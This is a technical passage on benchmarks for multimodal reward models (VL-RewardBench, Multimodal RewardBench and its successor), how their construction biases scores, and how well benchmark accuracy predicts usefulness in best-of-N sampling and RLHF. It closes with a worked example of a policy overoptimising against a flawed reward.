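The labels in a reward model's test set shouldn't come from a model similar to it. Suppose the reward model and the model that labelled the test set are each right on 80% of pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every pair, and the reward model will appear perfect.

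*ViLBench* (2025) compared vision-language models as reward models on several benchmarks and found that stronger models don't necessarily make better reward models, so developers can't safely skip testing by choosing the strongest model available. Developers should also have people check the policy's answers after training, but each attempt requires a training run, and a bad result doesn't show whether the reward model, the data or the training settings were at fault. Testing the reward model first can find problems earlier and with less compute, though RLHF may still work without such a test.

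### What "objective" can mean

Automated evaluation here can mean either that a reward model evaluates a policy's answers or that a benchmark evaluates the reward model by comparing its outputs with stored labels. People must make or check those labels, but only once. Li, Wei and colleagues checked 3,785 pairs for most of their benchmark. At 65 seconds per pair, checking them all once takes about 68 hours, and anyone can then use the labels to test a new reward model.

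How objective a label can be depends on the question. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, the label follows from it. If a description mentions a knife that isn't in the photograph, anyone can check. But if two descriptions are both accurate and one is livelier, no fact determines which is better. The label can then be objective only in the weaker sense that several people chose independently, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and most chose the same one.

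Benchmark builders often discard pairs on which people disagree or which differ only in style. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the benchmark can't show how a reward model handles matters of taste. *Omni-Reward* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for not testing reward models against specific written criteria, and argues that fixed preference pairs don't capture how much people's preferences vary. Its own benchmark includes preferences stated in free-form text. For example, people may disagree about which of two descriptions is better but agree about which one suits a reader who wants a short answer.

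### How VL-RewardBench was built

VL-RewardBench, released in November 2024, has 1,250 preference pairs, each with one image and one question. The pairs cover general questions (183), hallucination (749) and reasoning (318). Li, Wei and colleagues built the reasoning pairs differently from the rest, which affects the results.

The general pairs came from a human-checked part of VLFeedback and from WildVision, which collects preferences from users of online demos. The hallucination pairs came from the datasets POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Four small vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) then judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and each model's majority verdict counted. The team kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong.

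They reasoned that a pair that four models all get wrong probably reveals a general weakness rather than a quirk of one model. But the models may also contradict a label because the label itself is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in a large pool are wrong, and all four models contradict the label on half of the mislabelled pairs and 5% of the correctly labelled ones. About a third of the pairs that pass the filter would then have wrong labels.

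The pairs therefore had to be checked by people. Three of the researchers did this, and two more reviewed the results. They discarded a pair if the preferred answer was actually worse, if both answers were wrong, or if two correct answers differed only in style. They also discarded poor images and questions that called for specialist knowledge. They kept only 932 pairs, about one in four. The team tagged 895 pairs by type of error. In 531 of these, the error was about whether an object was in the image, as with the knife on the kitchen table.

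For the reasoning pairs, the team took questions with known answers from MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects, and MathVerse, which has mathematics problems with diagrams. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions. The team paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%, which gave 1,204 pairs, and GPT-4o drafted a label and a reason for each. The researchers then checked the drafts against the known answers. They preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, and if both were correct, they preferred the one with more complete and logical reasoning. They kept 318 pairs, without filtering them through the small models.

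To measure how far the annotators agreed, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On a sample of 100 pairs, kappa averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, depending on which two annotators the team compared. If there are two possible labels and both are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators agreed on 85% of pairs.

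### How the judges scored

Li, Wei and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models as judges. Each judged every pair five times, with the answers in random order to reduce position bias, and the majority verdict counted. The team reported overall accuracy, which is the share of all pairs judged correctly, and recommended the macro average, which is the mean of the three category scores. For GPT-4o, the macro average was

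$$\frac{49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5}{3} = 62.4.$$

GPT-4o's overall accuracy, 65.8%, was higher than its macro average because most of the pairs are about hallucination, where it did better than on general questions. The macro average gives the categories equal weight, so one pair from the smallest category, general questions, counts about four times as much as one hallucination pair. That category has only 183 pairs, so a score of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

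| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |

GPT-4o may have led on reasoning partly because it was used to make that part of the test. It wrote some of the answers and drafted all of the labels in that category. People checked the drafts, but when both answers were correct, they had to decide which reasoning was better, and GPT-4o's draft could have swayed them. On general questions and hallucination, where it had no such role, GPT-4o came second to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

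Li, Wei and colleagues concluded that the judges' main weakness was perception rather than reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of pairs about whether an object existed, and Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9% of pairs about recognising things such as text, places or faces. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Increasing model size also improved perception more than reasoning. Counting errors fell from 74.1% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to 55.9% with the 72-billion-parameter version, while scaling reduced reasoning errors by an average of 6 points.

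### What the filter did to the scores

This comparison is uneven because only the perception pairs were selected for being misjudged by small models. The effect is clearest for Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 19.1% on hallucination pairs, which it had helped to select by getting them wrong, and 51.1% on reasoning pairs, about the same as guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no part in the filtering, did better on hallucination than on reasoning. The results show that many judges failed on basic perception, but not that perception is generally harder to judge than reasoning.

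The filter also means that 50% isn't a neutral baseline on VL-RewardBench. Because the benchmark consists largely of pairs that small models got wrong, a score below 50% shows that a judge shares many of those models' mistakes. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 43.0%, which is lower than random guessing would score, but random guessing isn't a better way to judge answers. A new model could raise its score by making different mistakes rather than fewer.

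The same effect may explain a result that Li, Wei and colleagues found surprising. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one verdict per pair to 62.7% with a majority of seven. But when Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B went from one verdict to five, their accuracy fell by 1.7 and 2.6 points. Voting strengthens whatever tendency a judge already has. If each verdict on a pair has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. On pairs chosen to mislead models, many judges will be right less than half the time, so voting will make them less accurate.

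The team also tested the judges on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks. Scores were higher, and Gemini models exceeded 95%. This confirms that the filter found difficult pairs, so 62% does not estimate how often a judge would be right on ordinary answers.

The 95% isn't a safe estimate either, because three of the source datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) contain text-only shortcuts. A judge that hasn't trained on these datasets can't have learned all the shortcuts, but some pairs may still be easy to guess from the wording. During RLHF, a reward model scores the policy's own answers, which may be harder or easier to compare than either set of test pairs.

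A reward model may also have trained on some of the test questions, because RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and POVID are popular sources of training pairs. LLaVA-Critic's training data, for example, included feedback from RLHF-V. Developers should remove overlapping pairs before they rely on a hallucination score. Despite these limitations, judges that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to produce larger gains in best-of-N sampling.

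### Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025), from a team at Meta, is a broader test with 5,211 pairs. It covers six areas: the correctness of long answers, people's preferences between long answers, specialist knowledge, reasoning, safety, and short questions about images. The team didn't use judges' failures to select pairs, so 50% is a more natural baseline than it is for VL-RewardBench.

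Experts annotated 2,421 of the pairs, although Yasunaga and colleagues describe the benchmark as expert-annotated. These pairs cover long general answers, specialist knowledge and mathematics. The experts earned $250 an hour and included specialists in each of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. The labels for the other 2,790 pairs came from existing answers or an automatic check. For a LaTeX coding task, for instance, a program turned the model's code into an image and compared that image with the original.

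For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers chose one answer with the right result and one with the wrong result. Because the same model wrote both, their style reveals little about which is right. Experts then checked the reasoning in the answers with the right result and found flaws that led the researchers to discard 40% of the remaining examples.

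Experts also disagreed at first. In pilot tests, all three annotators gave the same verdict on an answer's correctness only 61% of the time. Some had objected to details they couldn't verify from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues changed the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, which raised the figure to 75%. Unanimity among three people is a stricter measure than agreement between two. When one of three people dissents on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so 75% unanimity means that two annotators agree 83% of the time on average, close to the 85% estimated above for VL-RewardBench.

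The best judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both scored 72.0%, followed by GPT-4o with 71.5%. On long answers to general questions, all three predicted people's preferences better than they recognised errors. When both answers were correct or both incorrect, they picked the preferred one about 68% of the time. When only one was correct, they picked it about 63% of the time. Training a policy with such a judge could make its answers more pleasing without making them much more accurate.

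The safety scores are especially easy to misread. In 508 pairs, the question asks for an unjustified guess about a person in a photograph, such as whether they are rich or poor. The right answer is always "unclear", so a reward model can pick it without seeing the photograph. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of simple reward model on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% on these pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. They attribute the difference to answer length, which had opposite effects on the two models' scores. Neither figure shows whether the model can recognise social bias.

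Another 500 safety pairs are about whether a meme is hateful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on these, at only 60.6%. The licence for the memes doesn't allow Yasunaga and colleagues to publish them, so other researchers test on the remaining 4,711 pairs. Without the memes, GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 71.5% to 72.8%. Small differences between published scores may therefore come from which pairs were used.

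### Multimodal RewardBench 2

The successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, December 2025), is mainly about models that generate images. Its 4,000 pairs are split equally among four tasks: creating an image from text, editing an image, writing answers that mix text with images, and reasoning about images. Only the reasoning pairs are close to the work of a reward model for vision-language models, and even some of their answers include images, such as sketches made while solving a problem.

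For the three image-generation tasks, nine models judged each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or more) agreed. Unlike the filter for VL-RewardBench, this one doesn't favour pairs that the models got wrong. But it was applied before people labelled the pairs, so it would also have removed any pair on which almost every model agreed on the wrong answer. Such shared mistakes are the hardest to catch by comparing one model with another, and a benchmark for reward models ought to include them.

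Three annotators then rated the remaining pairs without knowing which models had produced the answers. Hu and colleagues removed pairs with widely different ratings, an average close to the middle of the scale, or a tied vote. About half of the pairs were left, and the annotators agreed on these 95.6% of the time. This is much higher than for the earlier benchmarks, but it was measured after the disputed pairs had been removed. Hu and colleagues compare the judges with human accuracy of more than 90%, and part of the gap between judges and humans exists because the chosen pairs are ones on which people agree.

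The reasoning pairs had to meet a stricter standard. The better answer had to reach the correct result, and all three annotators had to find its reasoning free of major errors. The worse answer reached either the wrong result or the right one by reasoning that all three annotators considered seriously flawed. A judge therefore can't always find the better answer by solving the problem and comparing results.

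| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,250 | 5,211 (4,711 public) | 4,000 |
| Answers to judge | Text about images | Text about images, including code | Mostly generated images; 1,000 reasoning pairs |
| Source of labels | Existing datasets and GPT-4o drafts, checked by the researchers | Experts for 2,421 pairs; known answers or automatic checks for the rest | Three annotators; known answers as well for reasoning |
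| Human agreement | Kappa of 0.70 | 75% unanimous on correctness | 95.6% after removal of disputed pairs, for image generation |
| Best judge at release | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 62.5% (macro) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 72.0% | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.3% |

All three benchmarks test only pairs of answers. To test longer rankings, Yang and colleagues used 240 prompts based on real users' questions about images. Eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-7B, answered each prompt, and people ranked all eight answers. Random guessing would pick the best of eight answers 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair.

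A pairwise test also can't show whether a judge is too lenient, because the judge must always choose one answer. This matters when a judge decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) evaluates 27 vision-language models as judges of AI agents that operate computers. It averages the share of successful attempts that a judge accepts and the share of failed attempts that it rejects. Successes and failures are split 43 to 57, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have an accuracy of 57% but an average of only 50%.

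### Scores in 2026

Reward models have improved on VL-RewardBench since GPT-4o scored 62.4%. *MSRL* lists a macro average of 71.4% for R1-Reward, and its own 8-billion-parameter judge reached 75.9%. The pattern of errors has changed too. R1-Reward scored 85.7% on hallucination but only 63.8% on general questions and 64.8% on reasoning, and Skywork-VL Reward shows a similar gap between hallucination and reasoning. Part of the improvement on hallucination may come from training on pairs from the same kinds of sources as the benchmark's, so the high scores don't prove that these models have solved the problem of perception.

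The choice of average can also change the size of a lead. Li, Fan and colleagues' largest reward model adds a single linear layer to a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B. They trained this layer, without human preference labels, to score real captions above altered copies. The model's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 72.4%, 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its macro average was 64.9%, only 2.5 points higher. On general questions, it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o (47.5% against 49.1%).

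Some benchmarks are also too small to separate the best models. On Multimodal RewardBench, the same reward model scored 73.3% and GPT-4o 72.8%. Li, Fan and colleagues calculate that establishing a difference that small would take 13 times as many pairs.

*MJ1* reports a score of 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 4,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the two are effectively tied. That is still a good result for a much smaller model. The MJ1 model started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which scored 58.5% in Hu and colleagues' test before any special training as a judge.

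There is less evidence about newer general-purpose models. *RubricRM* (2026), a paper on judging generated and edited images, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% on the text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues report the same figure for Gemini 3 Pro, so the result isn't evidence of progress. It also doesn't show how well Gemini 3.1 Pro judges written answers about images. Companies have since released stronger models, so the scores here may underestimate the best current judges.

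Reasoning about images remains difficult for most judges. On the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% and GPT-5 70.2%, but GPT-4o scored only 51.9%, and the best open model not trained specifically as a judge scored 57.3%. Training on preferences hasn't always helped much. UnifiedReward, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 55.1% on reasoning pairs with text-only answers, compared with 53.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself.

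Many judges also prefer answers that contain images, even when the reasoning is worse. When only one of two answers included an image, GPT-5 picked the better answer 88.2% of the time if that answer had the image, but only 38.9% of the time if it didn't. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by adding images to its answers, even if they didn't help solve the problem.

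## Does a higher benchmark score mean a more useful reward model?

A benchmark can help developers choose a reward model only if higher-scoring models also tend to be better at choosing among a policy's answers or at training the policy. Li, Wei and colleagues tested this for VL-RewardBench and found a very strong correlation. Later studies have found weaker relationships, and a few cases in which the lower-scoring reward model was more useful.

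### The best-of-8 test

Li, Wei and colleagues had two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, the set of college-level questions. Six vision-language models then judged the answers in pairs and chose one for each question. Judges with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench chose correct answers more often. The correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement on MMMU-Pro was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When GPT-4o, the strongest judge, chose the answers, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

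These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six judges. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.946 runs from about 0.58 to 0.99, and the interval for 0.914 starts at 0.40. The second policy doesn't add much independent evidence because the same six models judged its answers.

MMMU-Pro is also one of the two sources of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so the benchmark and the test share material. Because each question has a known answer, a judge that can solve the question can pick the answer that matches its own, so a generally stronger model would do better on both. The benchmark would still distinguish strong judges from weak ones, but it might not separate judges of similar ability or predict how well they choose between captions, where there is no problem to solve.

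Choosing among eight answers is also an easier task for a reward model than training the policy, because the reward model only has to rank answers the policy would have produced anyway.

### A comparison with more models

Yang and colleagues tested 18 models on VL-RewardBench and on 240 prompts about images. For each prompt, the model had to pick the best of four answers, which people had already ranked. Calculated from their results, the correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.47 across all 18 models. It is 0.70 among the 11 general-purpose models, which acted as judges without special training.

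The largest mismatch is Yang and colleagues' own reward model. It had the highest score on VL-RewardBench, 82.2%, but found the best of four answers 62.5% of the time. GPT-5 scored 75.0% on VL-RewardBench and found the best answer 87.1% of the time. (GPT-5 had also written some of the answers, which may have helped it.)

Training data could explain part of this. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model on VLFeedback, POVID, RLAIF-V and WildVision, all of which are sources for VL-RewardBench. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they used also appear in the RLAIF-V training data. On these pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models that had never seen the data scored between 60% and 64%. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned models did no better than the others. An advantage of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark adds four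 or five points to the overall score without making the model a better judge of new answers.

There is less evidence about training. In Yang and colleagues' GRPO experiment, the design with the higher average benchmark score also produced the better policy, but the experiment compared only two designs. Chen and colleagues' DPO results suggest a much weaker link. MM-RLHF-Reward scored about 20 points lower than VL-MDR on VL-RewardBench, but the resulting policies' win rates differed by only 1.2 points.

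A benchmark's format can also affect which reward model looks better. When Yang and colleagues built reward models on Qwen3-VL-4B, the version that scores answers separately did 2 to 4 points better than the version that scores them together on the three image benchmarks that use pairs of answers. But it found the best of four answers only 49.6% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the other version. A developer who relied on the pairwise scores might have chosen the wrong version for GRPO or best-of-N sampling.

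### A reward model trained on altered captions

The most direct evidence against relying on benchmark scores comes from an October 2026 preprint by Li, Fan and colleagues. Their reward models are unusually simple, which makes it easier to see how the training data affect the scores.

They start with a frozen Qwen3-VL, meaning that its parameters stay the same throughout. The model processes an image $v$, a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$, and each of its layers computes a hidden state for every token. Li, Fan and colleagues take the hidden states $h_t$ from one layer, average them over the tokens of the answer, and multiply the result by a vector of learned weights $w$:

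$$s_w(v,q,y) = w^\top \, \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t \in y} h_t^{(N-k)}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $N$ is the top layer, and the chosen layer is $k$ layers below it. The weights, called a linear head, are the only part that training changes. The linear head for the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 weights.

The choice of layer matters a good deal. The best layer was 4 below the top for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below for the 4-billion model, and 12 below for the 8- and 32-billion models. With the 4-billion model, using a lower layer instead of the top one added 5.8 points on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. Li, Fan and colleagues used that benchmark to choose the layers, so they treat it as development data and test on other benchmarks.

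In each training pair, the preferred answer is a real caption from the web and the rejected answer is an altered copy. Most alterations change words for colours, numbers, sizes or positions, so that a red fence becomes a blue one. Others reorder the sentences, attach the end of another image's caption, or replace the whole caption with another image's. Simple text edits can produce about 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

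The loss is a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that compares each real caption in a batch with every altered one:

$$\frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{i,\,j} \log\!\Big(1 + e^{-\beta (s_i^+ - s_j^-)}\Big).$$

Each term is the usual $-\log \sigma$ of a difference in scores, written out in full. The score $s^+$ is for a real caption and $s^-$ is for an altered one. A batch of $B = 8$ pairs gives 64 comparisons. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the differences and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

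### Equal scores, different strengths

Li, Fan and colleagues tested whether a benchmark score shows what a reward model has learned by training two heads on different parts of the same data. They divided the pairs using CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. One head learned from alterations that clearly lowered CLIP's score, and the other from alterations that hardly changed it.

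The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. But on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. This gap of 6.4 points is almost three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. On reasoning pairs the order was reversed, at 63.4% and 56.8%, though this gap rests on fewer pairs and could be chance. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the head trained on alterations visible to CLIP scored 4.4 points higher on hallucination, while the two heads were 1.6 points apart on Multimodal RewardBench.

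The heads may differ partly because of where the alterations appeared in the captions. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs, the alteration came after this limit, and the pairs with no change in CLIP's score came from this group.

This experiment is good evidence that a single average score can hide different strengths. It is weaker evidence against benchmarks in general, because another benchmark showed the difference. A developer who wanted fewer hallucinations could have used the hallucination score to identify the better head.

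### Choosing among a policy's own answers

Li, Fan and colleagues then used their heads for best-of-16 sampling. Two Qwen3-VL policies, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, answered 2,500 prompts. These included 500 difficult questions about photographs, written by Claude, for which the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| How the answer was chosen | VL-RewardBench accuracy | 2B policy | 8B policy |
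|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | – | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Most common of 16 answers | – | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-2B | 57 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 67 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 68 | 76.2 | 74.0 |

The untrained model rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. This method scored about 11 points lower than the 8B head on VL-RewardBench but chose better answers from the 8B policy. The 2B head also did better than the 8B head on this policy's answers, although it scored more than 5 points lower on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The order was reversed for the 2B policy, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

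How much a reward model helped depended mostly on the policy. The 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so taking the most common answer didn't help much, and any outside judge did better. On the MathVista and MMMU question sets, where the most common answer was more reliable, choosing it beat using the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A benchmark with fixed answer pairs can't show developers which situation they will face.

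### Learning from the policy's mistakes

In the last experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues retrained the 2B head on the policy's own answers. A program checked answers to mathematics and other factual questions against known solutions. It checked captions with CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption names with a list of the objects in the image. The researchers paired correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt, which gave 3,462 training pairs, about 30% of them captions.

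The next table shows how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, averaged over two policies and two sets of prompts:

| How the caption was chosen from 16 | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| At random | 39% |
| 8B head trained on altered captions | 40% |
| 2B head retrained on checked answers | 32% |
| Perfect choice | 8% |

The figure was 37% without selection, when the policy wrote a single caption by always taking the most probable next token. The retrained head lowered it by 5.1 percentage points (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). The 8B head trained on altered captions did no better than a random choice.

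Yet retraining lowered the 2B head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.9% to 61.5%, and on the benchmark's hallucination pairs from 76.9% to about 69%. The retrained head was worse at recognising hallucinations in the benchmark, even though it was better at preventing them in the policy's captions.

This result calls for caution because the training pairs came from the same groups of answers that the researchers later used for testing. When they left out all the pairs from one set of caption prompts, the improvement on that set was 4.1 points instead of 6.3, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for new prompts.

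CHAIR also supplied both the training labels and the test results. A head could lower the CHAIR rate by preferring captions that name fewer of the listed objects, even if those captions were vague or wrong in other ways. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the captions with a separate measure.

Retraining doesn't always lower benchmark accuracy. It raised the 2B head's accuracy on the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 53.3% to 53.9%. With the 4B model, a head trained first on altered captions and then on checked answers gained a point on VL-RewardBench, reaching 69.0%. A reward model may therefore be able to learn from a policy's mistakes without becoming less accurate on other answers.

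Better selection didn't clearly lead to better training. The researchers trained the 2B policy with DPO on each of three sets of pairs. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an absent object. This fell to 41.4% with the program-checked pairs, 39.0% with pairs chosen by the 8B head, and 41.2% with pairs of random answers labelled at random. The program-checked pairs led to the lowest share of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned. Since random pairs produced much of the improvement, we can't tell from this experiment which reward model is better for training.

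### Why the scores and the results differ

Part of the explanation follows from the loss. If the head could assign any score to any answer, and we ignore the comparisons between a caption and its own altered copy, the best possible score would be

$$s^*(v,q,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p(y \mid v,q)}{\bar q(y \mid v,q)} + C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer among real captions, $\bar q$ is its probability among altered ones, and $C$ is a constant. The score is high when an answer looks more like a real caption than an altered one. It doesn't directly measure how many mistakes the answer contains.

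The head learned from altered captions, which mostly have the wrong colour, number or position, or an ending from an unrelated photograph. If a policy adds a nonexistent knife to its description of a kitchen table, the head may not penalise it much, because the mention fits the scene and reads like part of a normal caption. Benchmark pairs are closer to the altered captions than the invented knife is, because they often contain errors that someone inserted or marked.

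Another test by Li, Fan and colleagues supports this. They added captions with a single planted error to the policy's 16 candidates. Every scorer ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time, but the difference in score was small, between 0.3 and 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within the group. The heads could detect an error when the captions were otherwise identical, but that wasn't enough to find the most accurate of 16 captions that differed in many ways.

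*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical study of text models, argues more generally that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those the reward model scores during RLHF.

Text models also show that errors can matter more or less depending on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified form of training in which the push towards or away from an answer is

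$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. An error on a very improbable answer has almost no effect because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Ranking accuracy counts it the same as an error on an answer the policy writes all the time.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the policy describes the kitchen table in one of three ways: vaguely but correctly (60% of the time, with a true reward of 0.5), with an invented knife (35%, reward 0), or accurately and in full (5%, reward 1). The average reward is 0.35. The push that training gives each description is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for the vague description and only 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.03 for the full one, so training at first favours the vague one. Now suppose the reward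 model wrongly scores the vague description 0 and the one with the knife 0.1. The average falls to 0.085, and the pushes become −0.05 for the vague description, +0.005 for the one with the knife and +0.05 for the full one. The reward model has ranked one pair wrongly, but the full description now gets the largest upward push.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These versions usually predicted a text model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

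### Accuracy and results in text models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and results on a larger scale. They trained ten text reward models on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

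$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimised for the substitute and for the true reward. If optimising for the true reward raised the average from 2 to 6 and optimising for the substitute raised it to 5, the result would be 0.75.

More accurate reward models generally did better. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy predicted selection better than training. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. (These experiments used PPO without a KL penalty.)

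Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N sampling better when it was measured on the same kind of question. On mathematics prompts, the results had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. This fits the experiment with the two heads, where a difference was visible in the hallucination score but not in the average score. For PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics pairs barely predicted the results on mathematics prompts, with a correlation of 0.15.

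The mismatch between benchmark answers and the policy's answers does not seem to be the full explanation. When Wen and colleagues replaced the answers in their test pairs with ones written by the policy's starting model, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N sampling, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers affected the correlation more than which model had written them. The most informative pairs contained a very good answer and a mediocre one for PPO, and a mediocre answer and a poor one for best-of-N sampling.

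The two studies may disagree because their reward models have different faults. Randomly flipping labels makes a reward model less accurate without teaching it a particular wrong pattern. The heads in Li, Fan and colleagues' study learned from different kinds of comparison, so each could be good at one kind and poor at another. Real preference data contain both random mistakes and patterns such as text-only shortcuts.

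### How much weight a score deserves

The strong correlation on MMMU-Pro and the failures in the 2026 preprint are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of reward model. Li, Wei and colleagues compared general-purpose models that write out their verdicts, on questions with known answers. Li, Fan and colleagues compared small heads that learned mostly from altered captions. These heads aren't typical reward models, and on Multimodal RewardBench 2 the frozen 32-billion-parameter model did better as a generative judge (64.6%) than with a trained head (59.9%). The preprint's results show that benchmark rank can be a poor guide to usefulness, but they don't show how often this happens with the larger judges that developers use for RLHF.

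A large gap on a benchmark is therefore a reasonable basis for rejecting the weaker reward model. In the same preprint, a head trained to prefer human captions to the policy's captions scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. The captions it chose also contained more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones, so rejecting it because of its score would have been correct. A lead of two or three points is much less informative, especially if the reward model was trained on data from the benchmark's sources.

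To choose between closely matched reward models, Li, Fan and colleagues recommend testing how well each one picks the best answer from those generated by the developer's own policy. Wen and colleagues' results suggest collecting more answers to each prompt for such a test, because this predicted the final policy's quality better than spending the same annotation budget on single pairs of answers for more prompts.

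## What happens when a model is trained against an unreliable reward?

A reward model's mistake affects only one answer when the model is used to pick from several finished answers, but in training it changes the policy and so affects later answers too. The formula for the optimal policy in the first section shows the size of this effect.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs. Asked how many there are, the policy answers "two" 80% of the time and "three" 20% of the time. The reward model miscounts and scores "three" higher by 1. At the optimum, the odds of the false answer are

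$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{three})}{\pi^*(\text{two})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential is about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the policy gives the false answer 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exponential is about 55, and the policy gives the false answer 93% of the time.

If the reward model scores "two" as 0 and "three" as 1, the average reward equals the share of false answers. With the smaller $\beta$, a developer watching the reward would see it rise from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 80% to 7%.

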